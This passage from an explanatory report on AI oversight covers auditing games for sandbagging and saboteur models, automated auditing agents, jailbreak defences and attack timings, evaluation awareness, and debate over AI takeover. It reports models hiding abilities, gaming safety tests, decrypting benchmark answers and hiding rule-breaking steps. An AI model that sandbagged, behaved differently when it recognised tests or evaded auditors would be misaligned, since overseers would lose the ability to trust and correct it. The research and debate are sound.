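In the first phase the team classified only Oak correctly, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase it got two right, Cedar and Maple. A standard score for such estimates is the average squared gap between each probability and the truth, so lower is better. The team scored 0.63 and then 0.45, while answering 50% for every model would have scored 0.25. The team may have exaggerated its confidence, but even with less extreme probabilities it would have misclassified most of the models.

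The second phase went better because the team began training a model on a single correct answer to a test question and checking whether its score on the test rose. A model that is hiding an ability often recovers it after one example, and Cedar did. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking tasks or on Yew. Later analysis suggested that it would have shown that Oak was hiding its hacking ability and that Yew was not hiding any ability.

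Some harmless models also improved after this training, so improvement is not a reliable sign of sandbagging. But the training restored full performance in every sandbagging model, so Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before testing them, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. Like renaming the compiler in 1988, the training works even if no one has identified the problem first. It may work less well on a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons than on one that responds to a password.

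False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the game, where presumably fewer than two in five models are flawed. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 are sandbagging, and an audit catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. A developer who delayed a release after every alarm would be wrong about five times out of six, and might soon start ignoring the alarms.

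### Automated auditors

AI auditors can repeat an auditing game as often as researchers like, whereas people can play it only once because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such auditors. One played the game that Marks and colleagues had set for human teams and found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Success depended heavily on tools for reading the audited model's internal state and searching its training data, which outside evaluators often lack.

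Pooling attempts helped less than it could have. If the attempts were independent and a right answer were easy to recognise, four would be enough to reach 43%. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so different copies may have made the same mistakes. The results may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test it.

A second agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and 88% of them distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

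People and agents did well together in a later game. Anthropic uses its current models to help build and check the next ones, so a model that sabotaged this work could damage its successors. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tool called Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models. He classified all five correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss.

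On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually marked the incriminating transcripts correctly, but it left them out of its overall summary, and they barely changed the average scores. Bowman found these transcripts by reading the ones with the worst scores.

These saboteurs were easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. In one transcript, a saboteur wrote that it might be in a test and that refusing an unauthorised request might earn it trust, and then it refused. It also wrote that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, which exposed it.

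Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger and more varied set of targets. They took 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and inventing citations, and trained each into four models by different methods, making 56 in all. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Some of the results were:

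| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that gave the model many unfinished texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the model | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

These rates are generous because the nine wrong guesses cost nothing, and all 56 models had something to find.

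Two of the tools made the agent worse. The honesty tool often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's summaries steered the agent towards dramatic theories such as self-preservation, and it then questioned the model only about a third as often. Agents also neglected good tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they had to write the unfinished texts themselves, they never tried the technique.

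A flaw can also be in a model's work, where it may be harder to see. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), a red-team researcher carried out projects on ten research questions, completing some projects honestly and sabotaging others. Auditors received the record of one project at a time and had trouble telling whether it had been sabotaged.

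### Do auditors improve with practice?

So far, better tools explain most of the measured gains. AuditBench's agent did not carry lessons from one run to the next, so the rise from 35.5% to 58% came from the tools. AISI's blue team improved in its second phase, after getting permission to train the models.

Before the main contest, the same team had also played a 40-hour trial game against simpler models and learned the results. It missed only one sandbagger in the trial but did much worse in the main contest. The opponent had changed too, so this doesn't show that practice is useless. The red team had made only a token effort in the trial, and the trial had helped it learn that a model trained to copy a genuinely weaker one was harder to catch. Both sides gained experience, as insurgents and the coalition did in Afghanistan, but the red team used it better.

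Measuring the auditors' own learning curve would take a different experiment:

1. Each auditor investigates ten flawed models in random order, with a few harmless ones mixed in. Random order keeps the later models from being easier on average.
2. Everyone keeps the same tools throughout.
3. After each model, half the auditors learn the answer and hold a debrief. The others learn nothing until the end.
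4. Researchers record how long each auditor takes, how many flaws they find and how many false alarms they raise.
5. Everyone finishes with a model made by an unfamiliar training method, to check that they have learned to find flaws and not just the traces of one method.

If practice raised auditors' success rate from 35% to 55%, researchers would need about 93 early audits and 93 late ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. About 47 people could supply these if researchers compared each person's first two flawed models with their last two. At eight hours a model, the pace of AISI's trial game, auditing the flawed models alone would take nearly 3,800 person-hours, more than 13 times the total for AISI's whole game. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results.

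AI auditors would be much cheaper than human ones. AuditBench's design suggests that it involved more than 11,000 runs. Researchers could let some agents keep notes from earlier audits, wipe the others' memory and compare the two groups. The result might not apply to people, since Anthropic found that its agents sometimes failed in ways a person would not, such as losing track during a long investigation.

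### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

The main objection to all these games is that a planted flaw may differ from one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that this changes a small part of the model's internals in ways that are easy to read. A flaw that developed gradually might be spread more widely through the model and harder to find.

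AuditBench provides some support for this worry. When researchers planted behaviours using invented documents that described them, and used the weaker of two methods to discourage confession, the agent's success rate averaged 51.3% across tools. When they used examples of the behaviour and the stronger method, the average was 22.2%. The 14 behaviours were the same in both cases, so the success rate fell by more than half because of how the researchers had made the targets.

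But planted flaws could also be harder to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. AISI's red team designed its models to defeat the auditors, which ordinary training does not do. It also trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models could sandbag without reasoning about it in writing. A model that decided to sandbag without being trained to might reveal this in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt when auditors tried to draw out its abilities.

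If the flaws planted in these games are easier to find than real ones, an auditor who misses them would probably miss real ones too, but finding them proves little. If they are harder to find, success is reassuring and failure is less alarming. Because it is uncertain which is the case, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of model. This avoids relying on one artificial method, though real training could still produce a model unlike any of those tested.

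Auditing tools have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's third agent helped reveal that Claude 4 models could drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. AISI also used Petri to run the simulated hacking tests reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), in which the model's attacks included creating fake identities. So methods that researchers have practised on planted flaws can work on real ones, though AISI's testers already knew what to look for from the summer's break-ins.

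Finding some real flaws doesn't reveal how many remain. Two teams working separately could make a rough estimate, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a model and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it has also found half of all the flaws, its 10 are half of the total, which is about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other as well.

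The models involved in the 2026 break-ins would be a more direct test, since their misbehaviour was not planted. Human auditors have already read about the incidents, so developers could use an AI auditor whose training text ends before July 2026. They could ask it to investigate those models alongside others that behaved better, and see whether it finds the problem without a hint.

### Learning from a single attack

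Developers also learn from attacks on models already in use, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer has forbidden. The attackers are people, so this experience is mostly about misuse, but it shows how quickly developers can learn to defend an AI system.

By 2024, some of the strongest defences against jailbreaks had failed within hours of release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers concentrate on learning from each successful attack instead of relying on a perfect defence. Once a developer notices a jailbreak, a language model writes many variants of it. The developer then retrains the filter that screens users' requests, using both these variants and harmless requests so that it learns to block only the jailbreaks.

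Peng and colleagues tried this with six kinds of jailbreak and three AI models. Given one example of each kind, their best filter cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of unseen, altered versions more than 15-fold, with hardly any increase in refusals of harmless requests. Without the language model's variants, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it made 1,000 attempts at variants for each kind.

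The experiment did not test whether defenders would notice a new attack, which is the hardest part of a first encounter. Peng and colleagues assumed that someone could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, but a bank facing a new kind of fraud may wait weeks to learn which transactions were fraudulent. They also prepared the altered attacks in advance, while real attackers can study the new filter before trying again. The approach suits only harms that build up gradually, because if one answer could help someone cause a catastrophe, learning from the first example would be too late to prevent it.

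*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have since adopted rapid response in commercial systems, including Anthropic's safeguards for its more dangerous models. It also warns that attackers could corrupt the examples a filter learns from. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial filter that automates most of the cycle. After a confirmed failure, one AI agent writes new training examples, a second screens them, and a third retrains the filter and decides what to do next.

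How quickly a filter adapts still depends on the attack. In tests of a similar system, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that the filter usually needed two rounds of updating to reach its best performance against a new kind of attack, but sometimes needed as many as 38. Its best performance was often lower against more complex attacks.

A developer also cannot rely only on attacks written by its own software. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which discusses lessons from Anthropic's filters, warns that a defence can become too closely fitted to artificial tests, and recommends regular attacks by people. Human testers also found that faults in the surrounding software could let attackers past a filter even when the filter itself was working.

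### How long do safeguards last?

AISI measures the result by timing its own experts. They pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and other sources give later times:

| Model | Forbidden subject | Expert time needed |
|---|---|---|
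| Earlier model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Model discussed in December 2025 | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |

The experts took 40 times as long to defeat the second model as the first, which shows that safeguards can improve quickly. They used a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to discover a new one for the second. AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection and faster repair of known jailbreaks. The safeguards may have improved more than the times suggest, because the experts were also gaining experience.

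The table mixes developers and subjects, however, so it does not show a general trend. The 5-hour and 10-minute figures come from *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) by Davies, who leads AISI's red team. The contrast between them suggests that developers have mostly protected what they worked on hardest. AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack, so safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable.

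Even the longest time was about one working day for an expert, though AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Nobody can be sure a repair has worked without testing it again. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI got past them in six hours, but AISI could not verify the final version. If a model's weights are public, its developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

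AISI had defeated every system it tested by late 2025, but some newer models are more expensive to attack. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. An attacker can choose whichever capable enough model is cheapest to attack, so the public gains less from the best safeguards while other developers lag.

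## Will experience with today's AI carry over to stronger systems?

Overseers have learned from break-ins, auditing games and jailbreaks, but all of these involved AI systems that people could still shut down. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that lessons from such systems will not be enough to make a far stronger one safe. Several reviewers of the book who also worry about AI think the lessons may well carry over.

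### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two periods. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI will cross from the first period into the second. Its options then change sharply, even if its abilities have grown gradually.
2. Some failures will appear only after the crossing, because an AI with no chance of winning has little reason to try.
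3. People will not survive the first of these failures to learn from it.

Overseers therefore have to develop their methods on weaker systems, and those methods must work the first time overseers face an AI capable of defeating them.

The second premise is the most disputed. A supplement to the book, reproduced in the comments on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, illustrates it with the question of whether to make a colleague called Bob dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still overrule him and deny him the real job. Researchers could try to fool an AI into believing it could take over, or read its internal state for signs of what it would do. But to apply the results to a superintelligence, they would need a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable, and they could not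 fully test that theory in advance.

A commenter in the same discussion shows how gradual growth can produce a sudden attack. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will act once the estimate reaches 23%. Its developers see 22 days of good behaviour and then an attempted takeover.

### Why critics expect lessons to carry over

Barak, the OpenAI researcher who wrote that review, objects that the book treats a gradual process as binary. He expects AI to do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then a manager's, while people with AI tools also become more capable. If models tended to pursue forbidden goals, he argues, this would cause visible and increasingly large failures along the way. He does not assume that people would respond well to those failures, and he thinks that if AI development ends in disaster, it will be because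 people "had many shots and missed them all".

Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, is sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would be fatal. But he expects that by then researchers will have worked with powerful AI for some time and seen it do noticeable harm. The book he is reviewing, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, needs to show that these changes would not help, and Shlegeris says it barely discusses them.

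Rob Bensinger of MIRI says his organization considers today's safety work relevant but insufficient. In the comments on Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the philosopher Will MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, when researchers may also have help from AI close to human ability and extra time won by keeping such systems under control. MacAskill puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at roughly 1% to 10%, and he supports slowing development at the most dangerous stage.

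These replies weaken the book's near-certainty of disaster more than its premises, and none of them shows that the lessons will carry over reliably. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues instead that the book's case cannot be tested. The objection has some merit, because good behaviour before the crossing cannot refute a theory that predicts it, but being hard to test does not make the theory false.

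### How continuous is progress?

Collier argues in *More Was Possible* that the "one shot" claim depends on AI leaping quickly from below human ability to far above it. If progress is continuous, she says, people will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs a leap. In the comments on Barak's review, he writes that even if the move from survivable failures to fatal ones is continuous, people still have to generalise from the first to the second.

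Yudkowsky is right that even gradual progress eventually crosses from safe systems to dangerous ones. But when progress is gradual, the last safe system is more like the first dangerous one. If the two are a few weeks of development apart, a method that worked on the first has a better chance of working on the second. Another commenter compares this to a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too.

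AI's overall ability seems to have grown gradually so far. Collier notes that AI has followed fairly predictable trends, and that it has spent much longer between the level of a "village idiot" and that of Einstein than Yudkowsky once predicted. Specific behaviours can change faster. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising safety tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

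Progress could also speed up. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes points out that current training by trial and reward works best where a computer can check the answer, as in chess or programming. People can judge ideas in any subject by whether they make sense, and an AI that gained this ability might improve quickly where it now learns slowly. AI could also take over the research that produces better AI. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating this research would fit three to five years of progress into one, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance of a much larger acceleration.

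### Do weaker systems show the same failures?

Barak doubts that a model would hide its goals perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Such a model would have to care only about taking over and be willing to wait for a later model to do it. He adds that many copies of a model will run at once, and some may reveal their goals. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 0.1% chance of acting too early, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. But copies of the same model tend to reason alike, so they may all wait.

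Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, describes a harder case in the same discussion. Suppose models above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, but a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the models that hide their intentions badly, which may differ in important ways from those that hide them well. Greenblatt thinks that researchers will probably get some useful examples before then, but that the work could easily go wrong.

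The break-ins of 2026 support Barak's prediction that failures would become visible and more serious before any catastrophe. They also match his fear that people would explain such failures away, since OpenAI restarted its test after several warnings. They provide little evidence about Greenblatt's case, because investigators found no sign that Anthropic's models were pursuing secret long-term goals.

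A researcher who worked with Barak on a study of covert behaviour also warns that the measured rate of misbehaviour may fall to zero and look like progress as models get better at recognising tests and developers train them against the misbehaviour they observe. Claude Fable 5.2 may be an early example. On a benchmark built to tempt models to cheat, peralice found that it almost never cheated in most environments and cheated in about 10% of runs overall, compared with about 30% for the next best model. The improvement was mainly on tests that were easy to recognise. In some runs it still misdescribed the numbers in its own code, and it seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as the next best model did.

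### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal state. The problem is worse than the one that spoiled the Sparrow missile's tests, because a model may change its behavior in response to being tested, which the target drones did not do.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that a model may behave well because it thinks people are watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises, and in 20% of both real cases and tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is 5.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%). If its successor recognises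 95%, the measured rate falls to 2.9%, even though its behaviour in real use is the same.

Researchers can look inside a model for the ability to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models as they read prompts from both settings. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model would correctly tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy could partly reflect differences in style between the prompts, and a model that internally distinguishes tests from real use may not act on the distinction.

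Findings seem to conflict on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. But in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness often seemed to shape what the model did. The effect may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps between tests and real use in the models that most often misidentified a test's purpose, and the sentence that sharply cut Fable 5.2's cheating also stated what the benchmark measured. It may therefore be more important to hide a test's purpose than to hide that it is a test.

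Developers have tried several remedies, each with a weakness:

- **Changing the model's internal state:** Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted as it would with real users. This needs access to the model's internals, and it may work less well on a model that learned the habit by itself.
- **Comparing tests with real use:** OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly. This works for common behaviour, but for attempts to escape control there may be few real cases to compare.
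- **Training for consistency:** Anthropic's published principles, which cheema quotes, ask Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test, but the company has not reported how well this works.
- **Showing that a model cannot scheme:** Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tested for abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers, and argued that the Gemini models of the time very likely lacked them. The argument stops working once a model passes the tests.

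In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. This gave the developer less information but avoided false reassurance.

### What models learn from published research

Cam's proposal to keep details of tests and oversight out of training text rests partly on two recent cases. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned unprompted about how its actions in training would affect its later behaviour, and Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a particular training method strengthens some behaviours. These cases show that models can apply knowledge of how training works, but they don't show that the knowledge came from published safety research or that removing such text would have made the models safer.

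Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) gives a clearer example of a model exploiting knowledge of a test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure facts on the web. In some runs Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. But filtering models' training data would not stop them from looking up how a test works when they can search the web while taking it.

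Developers also want AI to help with safety research, and a model would be worse at it if everything about tests and oversight were filtered out of its training data. They could train a separate model for that work, but it would need the closest watching. Keeping the details of individual tests private is easier to justify than hiding the whole field, because other researchers can still learn from the general methods.

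### Can earlier AI help?

Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* builds on a strategy in which AI does much of the research needed to make later AI safe. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an Anthropic study, tested part of this idea. AI agents looked for ways to reduce known faults in small models, such as answering confidently without knowing the answer. The researchers measured each fault with three to five benchmarks and held others back to check whether improvements were real.

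The researchers found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, while others hid a step that broke the rules. The experiment shows that overseers can give agents this kind of work and catch at least some of the cheating. But it covered faults that researchers already knew how to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares are most worried about faults that no benchmark would reveal, where a cheating assistant would also be harder to catch.

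### Do mistakes stay recoverable?

Developers stopped the 2026 break-ins once they understood them, and nobody has reported catastrophic harm. Those mistakes were recoverable. A commenter on Barak's review replies that success with one system does not protect people from the next, because one loss would be permanent. If each new generation of AI had a 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, people would have about a 60% chance of getting through ten generations without one.

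If overseers learned enough to halve the risk with each generation, starting from the same 5%, the chance of getting through all ten without disaster would rise to about 90%. If stronger AI became more dangerous as fast as overseers improved, the chance would stay at about 60%. Learning from experience can therefore help a great deal, but even the better case leaves about a 10% chance of disaster, far more than most people would accept.

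### Learning cycles per generation

How much overseers can learn between one model and the next depends partly on time. If a response cycle, from noticing a problem to checking the fix, takes C days and a much stronger model arrives every G days, overseers complete G/C cycles per generation. If C is 60 and G is 120, they can use the first cycle to find and fix a problem and the second to correct the fix.

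Sixty days is not unusually slow. OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in late May and understood the Hugging Face break-in about eight weeks later. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case, and by then it had tested several newer models.

MacAskill's forecast would make this schedule much tighter. If progress ran three to five times as fast, the step that now takes 120 days would take 40 to 24:

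| Days between much stronger models | Cycles if each takes 60 days | Cycles if each takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 | 6 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

If overseers complete less than one cycle of finding and fixing failures per model generation, they are still repairing one model when the next arrives. AI could speed up their work too, but not every step. Even with faster analysis, a failure that takes a month of real use to appear still takes a month.

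### Staged release and adaptation buffers

In a staged release, a developer gives a few people access first and widens it as they find and fix problems. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing only a weaker version at first because it feared misuse. Project Glasswing used the same approach to give software defenders a head start.

A small group of users also provides less experience with a model. Barak's argument depends on real-world use revealing failures while they are still small, so keeping a model from the public may delay the discovery of some failures. Staged release also doesn't stop a developer from using the model internally, where it could do the most harm if it is misaligned. Barak considers it risky for a company without competitors to use its models only internally.

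In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner proposes using "adaptation buffers". The Cognitive Revolution describes a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Society can use that time to strengthen its defences, for example by repairing software, instead of trying to stop the ability from ever spreading.

Readers of Toner's essay asked why governments should not slow development itself if they can coordinate, and worried that governments might be unable to restrict access later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues from the opposite side that restrictions are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. It warns that governments that neglect society's defences may later have to resort to harsher and less effective measures. Both objections,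 like the buffer itself, concern misuse. A misaligned model could be dangerous as soon as its developer begins to use it, before any buffer has helped.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model internally to improve future ones. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that safety and security work is exempt, and that the company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

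With a 60-day response cycle, the legal wait would give overseers at least one full cycle with each model before it helped to build its successor. Anthropic's 14 days would cover less than a quarter of one. The wait delays overall progress by less than it may seem, however, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect:

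| Milestone delayed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so neither independently confirms the other. Gould and Bostock's 126 days would give overseers about two extra response cycles before superintelligence. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would add less time than that. Lifland's estimates also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to large ones, companies could avoid it by improving their models in small steps.

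Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop rather than slow down slightly. Lifland is more positive, partly because even a short wait gives a company practice at waiting.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay by asking why the leader of the company winning the race should help set the race's speed. Amodei's newer plan partly addresses this concern by giving government the power to block risky training and releases. But Anthropic still has a commercial interest in where the law draws the line between a small improvement and a significant one.

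The deepest disagreement is over China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Parekh reports him saying that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.
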